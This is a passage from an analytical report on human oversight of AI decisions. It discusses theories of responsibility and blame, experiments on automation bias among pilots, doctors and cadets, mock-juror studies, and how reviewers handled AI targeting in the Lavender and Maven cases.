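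Baum and Laux avoid committing themselves to a theory of moral responsibility. They define oversight as requiring someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the process and able to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Organisations that rely on sign-offs may not meet this definition, because an employee who must approve every output can satisfy a requirement for a human in the process and still provide no oversight. Baum and Laux therefore think that Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, although regulators have since interpreted the GDPR rule as banning token reviewers.

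Approving and overseeing may overlap. A clerk whose signature is required for every decision is an approver, but if the clerk also reads every file and refuses a tenth of them, the clerk seems to be overseeing the system too. Baum and Laux would say that this clerk holds both roles. They allow this but warn that people who help run a process may lose the distance they need to criticise it. They suggest having somebody else review the overall pattern of decisions, or showing the clerk where an independent benchmark gives a different result.

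A supervisor can also lose distance from a system more gradually. Baum and Laux describe a doctor who has long worked with software that warns of danger in intensive care. The doctor can override any alert, but has come to recognise danger partly through the software's predictions and may miss the same patients it does.

On their account, supervisors can also matter when they don't intervene. An attentive supervisor who lets a good output through makes no causal difference to it, but would have stopped a bad one.

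### When the nearest person absorbs the blame

Elish connects the responsibility gap, in which nobody gets the blame, to the moral crumple zone, in which the wrong person gets too much of it. People want somebody to answer for an accident, and operators tend to become "liability sponges" who fill the gap, whether or not anybody planned it. Even experts who know better can contribute to this. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote early in its report that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

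*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea of a crumple zone to a nurse whose job is to check a medical chatbot. The chatbot recommends a medicine that the patient should not take, the nurse misses the error, and the nurse gets the blame. Whether this is unfair depends on details that the idea doesn't cover. A nurse with the patient's chart and ten minutes to read it probably deserves some blame, but one who sees only the chatbot's answer and has forty patients waiting deserves little or none. Elish's concept gives investigators a reason to look beyond the nearest person, but they still need an account of control to decide how much blame to shift to others. Vasquez, who could have seen Herzberg by watching the road, is a harder case than the nurse with forty patients waiting.

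The nearest person can also be useful to an organisation before anything goes wrong. In their criticism of "humanwashing", Wilson and colleagues object to the metaphor of the loop. In early robotics, the loop was a real circuit in which sensors sent information to a controller and the controller sent instructions to motors, and a human could be part of that circuit. Software that refuses a loan usually has no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping a friend in the loop only means keeping the friend informed. The phrase "human in the loop" can therefore suggest control when the human merely receives information.

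Wilson and colleagues recommend asking whether the human helps train the system or takes part in its decisions, how the human affects those decisions, and what evidence there is of that effect. They say that if no effect is evident, the claim of human involvement is probably humanwashing. This test is sensible for advertisements but unfair to an attentive supervisor of an accurate system, who rarely has to intervene. A company could show that its supervisors are attentive by slipping known errors into the work and publishing how many they caught.

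### Owning words that a machine helped to choose

Speech raises a problem beyond blame, because a sentence can also express what somebody thinks. Engineers are developing brain implants for people who cannot speak. The user vividly imagines saying something, electrodes record activity in the area that plans movements of the mouth, and software turns the signals into a synthetic voice. A language model predicts likely words where the signals are unclear, so the output may include words the user did not choose.

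Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, distinguish control over whether to speak, control over the words as they come out, and a veto that stops speech partway. They think control over the words matters more than control over the path of a brain-controlled wheelchair, whose user may not care which way it crosses a room. Control over the words is also harder to achieve, because speakers often begin with only a "hazy" intention, such as to disagree, and find the words as they go, so the software has no finished sentence to match. Adding commands to start or veto speech delays the output, as *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices* points out.

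In Maslen and Rainey's view, however, ownership depends on endorsement rather than control over the words. Users own the content of an utterance if they would endorse it after critical reflection, knowing that the device had influenced it. They must either find that it fits their values, desires and beliefs, or be able to give other reasons for standing by it. People already do something like this when they tell a friend "you took the words out of my mouth". Conversely, if an implant voiced an intrusive thought word for word, the user could rightly disown it.

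Responsibility is a separate matter. A user who knows that the device sometimes misfires may be to blame for letting it produce an insult but not for the insult's content.

So an output counts as the user's own if they endorse it or would endorse it. But the device may help create that endorsement. Maslen and Rainey note that people learn what they think partly by hearing themselves speak. A user who hears a predicted phrase in what seems to be their own voice may come to believe they meant it. The requirement to reflect on the device's influence helps only if the user can tell which words the device supplied.

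Under the endorsement test, a minister who reads an aide's draft, agrees with it and delivers it owns the speech without having written it. Suppose instead that the minister first reads the text from a teleprompter and finds, too late, that it promises to close a hospital the minister wants to keep open. The promise fails the test, but voters can reasonably treat it as the minister's because the minister chose to speak without reading the draft. A speaker can therefore be publicly committed to something they don't endorse.

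If the aide publishes the speech under the minister's name without asking, the minister might agree with every line, and so own the content by Maslen and Rainey's test, but has not said anything. An output seems to need some act by the person, such as speaking, signing or pressing "send", before it counts as that person's statement. Endorsement then determines whether the statement also expresses what the person thinks.

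Maslen and Rainey's comparison with predictive text fits supervised AI well. Someone writing a text message sees the predicted words and must still press "send", while the implant's user hears the words only as they come out. An editor with an AI draft is like the person texting. The operator in the sales office is closer to the implant's user, but can only veto.

### The clicker agent and the editor

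The table shows how these accounts apply to two people. The clicker agent clicks to launch each telephone call but, as the plaintiff in *Collins* alleged, cannot skip a number or exercise any judgement. The editor receives an AI draft about a town's budget, rewrites half of it, and decides when to publish.

| Account | Clicker agent | Editor |
|---|---|---|
| Control and knowledge | Too little of either to deserve blame for a bad call | Enough to deserve blame for errors that a proper check would catch |
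| Tracking | The click does not depend on any reason for or against the call | The text changes with the editor's reasons |
| Tracing | Leads past the agent to a manager, if one understands the system | Leads to the editor, if the editor knows how AI drafts go wrong |
| Causal account | In the loop, but not an overseer | In the loop, and also an overseer if prepared and able to catch errors |
| Moral crumple zone | A risk if the agent takes the blame for unlawful calls | A risk only if the deadline makes checking impossible |
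| Humanwashing | Yes, if the company advertises human control over its calls | No, if the editor's changes are real |
| Endorsement | No words to endorse, because someone else does the talking | Owns every sentence the editor would stand by, including unchanged ones |

The sharpest disagreement about the clicker agent is between the causal account and tracking. The causal account depends on what would happen without the agent. No call would take place, so the agent is a necessary part of the process. Tracking depends on what would happen if the agent had a reason not to call. If the agent learned that the number belonged to a family in mourning, the call would still go out, so it does not respond to the agent's reasons. The courts that accepted clicker agents used the first test, which makes sense for deciding whether a machine dials by itself. The second is the better guide to whose act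 the call is, and it points to the managers who drew up the list rather than to the agent.

The accounts disagree about the sentences that the editor leaves unchanged. Suppose the draft correctly states that the council cut library spending by 12%. A careful editor checks the figure against the council's minutes, while a hurried one keeps the sentence because it reads well. Both would stand by the sentence, so by the endorsement test both own it. By the tracking test, only the careful editor owns it, because only that editor would have corrected it if the true figure had been 2%.

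Tracing avoids the strange result that the hurried editor could escape blame for a wrong figure by not checking it. Like the drunk driver, the editor lacked control when it mattered because of an earlier choice, in this case to publish without looking at the meeting minutes. The editor is therefore responsible for the figure if there was time to check it and the editor knew that AI drafts contain errors. If the publisher allowed three minutes for each article, the blame traces back to whoever set that limit.

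Even the careful editor may be less independent than the rewriting suggests. The AI draft presented the budget as a story about libraries, and the editor corrected the figures without considering whether bus services had been cut more. The editor still passes the endorsement test if they are happy with the result. But Baum and Laux's concern about judgement formed through a machine is a reason for the publisher to have someone who hasn't seen the draft read the budget.

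## Experiments on what supervisors catch and whom others blame

The careful editor of the town budget would have corrected the library figure if the AI draft had got it wrong. Psychologists test whether real supervisors catch such errors by planting some in a machine's advice and counting how many people notice. Other researchers describe an accident or a bad decision to members of the public and ask who deserves the blame. The two sets of results need to be compared, because blaming supervisors for errors that almost everyone misses would be hard to justify.

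### Students in a simulated cockpit

The classic experiments come from a NASA project in the 1990s. In *Automation*, Skitka describes how 80 students flew simulated flights with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

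Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Psychologists call these errors of omission. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, which are errors of commission, and only one student followed none. Although the students were a poor check on the aid, it raised the average score from about 84 correct responses to 89 because it was right about everything else.

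They failed even though they had enough time, information and authority. They had up to ten seconds to respond to a gauge, the correct reading was on the same screen, and they were free to ignore the aid. But the steering task never stopped, so they had little attention to spare.

Researchers then tried several remedies. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Adding a second crew member reduced neither. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more, but perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel that way.

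In a more encouraging experiment, reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified combat targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, except when the experimenters held them accountable. Accepting responsibility may therefore improve supervision in some settings, but an organisation can't assume that naming someone as responsible will make them attentive.

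### Doctors given wrong advice

Recent experiments have concentrated on medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

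Experience therefore helped, but was far from solving the problem. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more advanced trainees in breast imaging resisted automation bias much better, but it had only about 20 trainees, who read written descriptions instead of real images.

One might expect training in using AI to help doctors catch its errors more than medical experience does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six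 recommendations.

Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the planted errors did not affect scores on the three sound cases, the loss on the flawed ones averaged about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They had 12.5 minutes per case, so they were under much less pressure than the operator in the sales office. Every doctor had taken the course, so we can't tell from the trial whether it helped, but it wasn't enough to prevent the drop in scores.

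Pathologists did much better in a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where they reviewed cases with and without an AI system. Their accuracy got worse with the AI in only 32 of 5,264 observations, and 12 of those met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

The 12 harmful cases are about 0.2% of the total, partly because the AI was rarely wrong. It displayed an incorrect prediction in 120 observations. If all 12 cases came from those 120, the AI misled pathologists about 10% of the time when it was wrong. The pathologists still did far better than the radiologists, so automation bias is not equally severe everywhere.

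### Explanations can also persuade

Under the AI Act, overseers should be able to interpret a system's output. Explanations may help them do this, but can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

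Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied lists of sources, a kind of explanation that many current systems offer. Their assistant, CORA, searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. In the experiment it ran on Llama-4 Scout, a much weaker model than the best current ones. For each of 16 questions, 46 doctors in dermatology first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could revise their own.

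Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, and only one doctor did worse. But in 48 decisions the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These doctors show that a person can genuinely review an output and still be misled by it. They would pass most of the regulators' tests for genuine review, since they had relevant knowledge, formed their own view, examined the evidence and had full authority to disagree. Trusting a supported answer was also generally sensible, because CORA was right 93% of the time when the doctors judged that a source supported its answer and 66% of the time when they judged that none did.

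The citations may not have caused the whole difference. The doctors themselves judged which sources were supportive, so a doctor who already found CORA's answer plausible may have read its sources more generously. The numbers are also small. A better test would randomly attach relevant or irrelevant sources to the same wrong answer.

People also defer to AI more when its output is difficult to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. An explanation that makes an answer easier to check should help, but one that only makes the answer sound more reasonable may make supervision worse.

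### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Chanda's doctors resisted wrong advice more often than the radiologists did, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer, but the tasks were too different to be sure. *AI Consilium* summarises a more direct test, a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

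Recording a person's first answer would be useful for attribution even if it did not improve accuracy, because it shows what the person would have decided alone and so what the AI changed. A regulator who suspects a hiring manager of approving every AI recommendation could compare the manager's first choices with the final ones. But the manager would have to do the whole assessment before seeing the AI's, which removes much of the time saved by using AI.

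### Aircraft identification against the clock

Michael Horowitz, who helped develop the 2015 conditions for meaningful human control of weapons, has also tested how people use advice in a military task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), he and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

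In harder rounds, participants switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice. These rounds gave participants three seconds less and obscured the aircraft more heavily, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the shorter time. The time limit also applied to participants' own identification of the aircraft. Rushing people may weaken supervision by making them less confident in their own view, even if they then have time to consider the AI's advice.

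The researchers combined participants' knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into an index and estimated how often people at each level would switch after AI advice. The rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, but the measure counts every switch, including those that corrected a mistake.

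Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under from the earlier study. They estimated from a model that when the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

These rates probably make both groups look better than they were. The paper says it selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's answer, and it counts 1,592 of them. But 702 people completed five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been only about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the participant. The paper's totals therefore seem to include people who had already made the same mistake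 as the AI and had no reason to switch.

The practice scores allow a rough correction. The public identified 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets identified 77%. If each group did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, members of the public followed about 35% of the wrong advice that contradicted a correct answer, and cadets about 11%. The cadets' advantage would then be larger than the paper reports.

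The same problem affects the paper's finding that people rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, because that figure seems to include many trials in which people already agreed with the AI.

The cadets had studied military technology and received some teaching about AI, which the paper suggests may explain their results. But they were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they took the test three years after the public did. They were also better at the task, though the analysis adjusts for practice scores. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Along with the trial in Pakistan, the cadets' results suggest that knowing the task may protect people better than a general warning about AI errors.

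### Overseers with preferences of their own

A supervisor can also fail by introducing their own biases. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran the study in 2023 with simple statistical models instead of modern language models.

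Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either to hire for arithmetic work or to lend money to. Some decided alone, while others got recommendations from a "fair" system, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants about this difference and showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

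The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair system removed this preference, while the discriminatory system turned it into a preference for men. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality, partly because participants tended to favour applicants from their own country.

Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the AI would have earned most of them more money. The discriminatory system still changed who got the jobs and loans, because it influenced enough of the close choices. Any test that looks for rubber-stamping could miss this influence. A bank whose staff reject nearly half of a system's recommendations would seem to be making its own decisions, but the system's bias could still affect the results.

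An American hiring experiment found a closer match between the AI's suggestions and people's choices. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants saw neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions before selecting three of five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified. The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased it was.

In follow-up interviews, the European professionals said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre recommends monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions instead of relying on individual overseers. Monitoring would help here because a person choosing between two applicants can't see a pattern that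 appears only over thousands of choices.

### How much wrong advice people resist

The table makes several of these results easier to compare. The figures for the public and the cadets are the rough estimates based on their practice scores.

| Study | Supervisors | Wrong advice resisted | Main difficulty in comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students steering a simulated aircraft | 35% | They had another demanding task |
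| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | They would have misread some mammograms anyway |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | 46% | They would have misread some mammograms anyway |
| Chanda and colleagues | Doctors in dermatology | 65% | Counts only questions the doctor had first answered correctly |
| Kahn and colleagues | Young members of the public | About 65% | Assumes they did as well as in practice |
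| Kahn and colleagues | West Point cadets | About 89% | Assumes they did as well as in practice |

This range matters to a regulator who counts corrections to detect inattention. If a system makes 50 errors, reviewers who resist 20% of them would make 10 corrections, and those who resist 89% would make about 45. A low count might mean that nobody is reading the files or that honest reviewers have a difficult task.

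Counting overrides can also reward the wrong behaviour, because people often reject good advice. A review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Medical Economics, found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone. One reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate.

Catch rates measured in a laboratory may not hold on the job. Researchers plant many errors so that they have enough to measure. Advice was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms and half of the cases in the flawed-advice group in Pakistan, while the lung pathology system was wrong about 2% of the time. People who almost never see an error may stop looking for one, but participants in an experiment may look harder because they expect a trick. A laboratory session also can't reproduce years of working with the same software, or the consequences of harming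 a real patient.

Another weakness of the medical experiments is that most randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, which reports a trial in real clinics, found little sign that doctors copied the chatbot uncritically. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who had not. However, this comparison did not measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes the doctors caught.

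### What supervisors feel responsible for

The range of choices supervisors have also affects how responsible they feel. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten videos the drone got into trouble, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system blocked actions it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six options and others with four, two or one.

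The AI always left the right action available in the first nine rounds. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced a failure. They then rated how morally responsible they felt.

People with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four or six options. Those with one option also made faster and more accurate decisions, as expected, because the only available action was the right one. Removing wrong options did not significantly improve accuracy as long as at least two options remained.

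Participants with one option could still veto it, like Chiodo and colleagues' driver, who can accept or reject one route. But rejecting everything could not rescue the drone, and across all the groups people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. In this experiment, choosing between two actions gave people a sense of responsibility that the veto did not.

People can feel responsible without being responsible. A designer could exploit the result by offering an overseer one sensible action and one obviously bad one, which might make the overseer feel responsible without giving them a real choice. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Their paper is inconsistent about whether the number of options changed how participants rated the AI's responsibility. They report no change in the abstract, but their results include a significant difference between participants with one option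 and those with six.

### Whom mock jurors blame

Observers who were not supervising the machine may judge differently. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 Americans acted as mock jurors and divided fault for harm involving an AI system among the victim, the organisation that deployed the system, its user and the AI itself. About a third gave some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

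The AI's share of the blame often went to the user or the victim rather than to the organisation that deployed it. California's AB 316 can stop a company from blaming the AI, but it can't ensure that jurors will blame the company instead.

The shift can leave a victim with no compensation. Suppose a juror first assigns 45% of the fault to the victim, 35% to the company and 20% to the AI. If half of the AI's share moves to the victim, the victim's share rises to 55%, and many American states deny compensation to people who are mostly responsible for their own injury. The experiment also tested whether jurors change their findings when they know about such a cut-off. They rarely did, and those who did tended to give a new reason unrelated to the rule.

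Radiologists also risk more blame for missing something that an AI found. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) gave more than 1,300 American adults a story about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain bleed story, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. When the story didn't mention an AI, 56% sided with the patient, not significantly different from 50%.

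The radiologist therefore got little or no protection when the AI made the same mistake, and looked much worse when the AI got it right. The second result is understandable, since ignoring a correct warning seems more careless than missing a bleed without one. But jurors need to know how often the system raises false alarms before they can decide how careless it was to ignore the warning, because a system that flags almost every scan will also flag the real bleeds.

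Research on cars has found a similar focus on the human. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described fatal crashes in which a person and a machine shared control. When only one made a mistake, people mainly blamed that one, but when both did, they blamed the human more than the machine. The Florida jury also assigned more fault to McGee than to Tesla, although one verdict can't confirm the experiment, and those jurors had detailed evidence about what Tesla knew.

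### Blame without credit

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* that users deserve blame for bad AI-generated text but less credit for good text. Users may contribute little of the skill or effort that credit usually rewards, but they can still be blamed for carelessness. An employee who publishes an AI-generated report without reading it deserves blame if its figures are invented, but wouldn't deserve much praise if they happened to be right.

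*Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, tested public opinion among about 1,800 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave users more credit for a good text if the model had learned from the user's own earlier writing. The type of model mostly made no significant difference to how much they blamed users for harmful texts. So people seem to give credit partly for what the user contributed, even indirectly, but hold the user answerable for harm regardless of the model.

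This resembles the mismatch between owning an AI-written article and being liable for it. However, the public gives some users more credit than the Copyright Office does, because under the Office's view, training a model on someone's earlier work does not by itself make that person the author of a new output.

### Blame for errors that people rarely catch

The two bodies of research partly conflict. The mock jurors were not significantly more lenient toward the radiologist when the AI had made the same mistake, yet most of the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study erred when the AI did. The ordinary legal standard for negligence compares a professional with a reasonably competent one, and someone who makes an error that most competent colleagues would also make is not unusually careless. These experiments suggest that jurors may overestimate how well a competent supervisor would do.

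But people who miss an error may still have been able to catch it, so whether a high failure rate excuses them depends on why they failed. Skitka's students had accurate gauges in front of them, and the doctors in Pakistan had other diagnostic resources and several minutes for each case. A patient can reasonably expect a doctor to check a diagnosis even if many doctors don't. The operator handling eight sales calls at once has a much stronger excuse, because there is often no time to check.

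Doctors themselves expect to be held responsible. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten doctors, all of whom worried that colleagues might follow AI without thinking critically, which could amount to negligence. One said of prescribing that "it's still 100% on me". Another worried about how a record of accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendation might affect their liability. Regulators want such records to show that a human was involved, but a doctor may worry that they will be used in a future lawsuit.

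Blame can also make supervision worse. If jurors punish a radiologist more severely for overruling an AI that turns out to be right, the radiologist is safest agreeing with it whenever there is doubt. Some patients would then have unnecessary tests, and the radiologist's authority to disagree would mean less in practice. The experiments on wrong advice suggest that many supervisors already defer too readily, and fear of blame would give them another reason to defer.

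Real courts may handle this better than mock jurors. People in these studies usually read a short story and answer alone, whereas a jury hears witnesses from both sides and argues about the evidence. A radiologist's lawyer could call an expert to explain how often trained readers miss the same error under the same conditions. But jurors who have seen the injured patient may be less forgiving than people reading about an imaginary one. Vignette studies can't show which effect would be stronger, or how many disputes would settle before reaching a jury.

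Evidence about typical failures would also bear on the organisation's responsibility. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A hospital that knows its radiologists follow most of the AI's wrong suggestions can't reasonably rely on those radiologists as its only safeguard. It could have them record their own reading before they see the AI's, or give them fewer scans. An individual radiologist usually can't make either change.

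## What records show of supervisors at work

Experiments can measure how often radiologists tend to miss an AI's mistakes, but a hospital needs records of real work to learn what its own radiologists do on a busy shift. Few organisations publish such records, and most of the known figures come from leaked documents, interviews with insiders or companies' analyses of their own logs.

### Twenty seconds for each name on Lavender's list

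Israeli military intelligence used software called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. +972 Magazine's investigation *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reports that the software scored almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people.

The reported checking time of 20 seconds is an estimate by one senior officer, B., who described checking dozens of targets a day. Nobody timed the work. B. checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks, and described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Somebody also had to assess the expected harm to civilians before a strike, so the 20 seconds were only part of the human review. But the officers said nobody otherwise checked whether a supposed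 junior militant really was one.

Listening for a male voice could catch a mistake only if the software had picked a woman. B. said one common error arose when a militant gave his phone to a son or brother. The check would miss that error because the new user was also male.

Officers had checked more thoroughly at first. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them. The army then let officers adopt the software's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. A sample of 300 would have had a margin of error of about three percentage points, but it measured Lavender's accuracy only as the army was using it at the time. B. said the army lowered the required score on days when it ran short of targets, and that the software marked police officers and civil defence workers when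 the army defined militants more broadly. Even at the sample's error rate of about 10%, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 mistakes.

The software's speed did not force the army to make such short checks. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or roughly two hours for each of a hundred officers. At 20 minutes per name, the same officers would have needed about 15 eight-hour days. The army may not have been able to spare them for that long, and the list kept changing. But one officer defended the short checks by saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and time, which suggests that the army chose them because of its priorities.

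The IDF, Israel's military, rejects this account. It told *The Guardian* that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives, that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The directives don't contradict the officers' account, since staff may not follow them. The denial about AI is harder to believe. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of a military intelligence AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

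RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that, if the reports are right, the likely reasons for the hurried review were automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve targets. The officers' account adds a simpler reason, that the army told them they didn't need to check. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* that humans decided how the army used these systems. On this evidence, the commanders who approved the lists and set the required score did far more than B. to determine who died.

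### A thousand targets in a day

The American military's Maven Smart System, built mainly by Palantir, combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map. It labels possible targets and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike them. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, ten times as many as was possible before.

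RTÉ attributes the count of 1,000 to the *Washington Post*. A single team working through 1,000 targets one at a time over 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour for each.

Neither figure is a measured review time, and much of the review probably took place before the war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a target list compiled by the military over decades and scrutinised by its lawyers. Reviewers would normally look at a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that operators' time for review is "exceedingly small", but gave no number.

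Staffing figures are more informative. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The attention given to each target may have fallen by much less than the staffing. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If that was true of the 2,000, they did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else, so 20 people who only analysed would do a third as much.

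### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported that it killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, by the research group Airwars, says the group reached the same totals by identifying the victims.

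The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. In March, a White House spokesperson told Michigan Public (2026) that the United States does not target civilians. Central Command, which ran the campaign, would not comment on whether AI had a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Most reports attribute the error to an outdated record. Just Security reports that the school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base but gained its own fence and public entrances between 2013 and 2016. American target data still listed it as part of the base. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report relayed by The Decoder. CNN's sources, summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, said that for the sake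 of "expediency" officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the targeting platform displayed alerts.

The role of AI is disputed. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled and reviewed the target list, and say the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. They think AI might have prevented the strike by comparing satellite images or finding the school online. Bloomberg's sources, as summarised by EconoTimes, say that Maven recommended the site, that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike.

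These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people maintained the faulty record and Maven may then have turned it into a recommendation. It is still unclear whether reviewers would have checked the site more carefully if a colleague had recommended it. Answering that would require the Pentagon to publish what the reviewers saw, how long they looked and what they did about the alerts.

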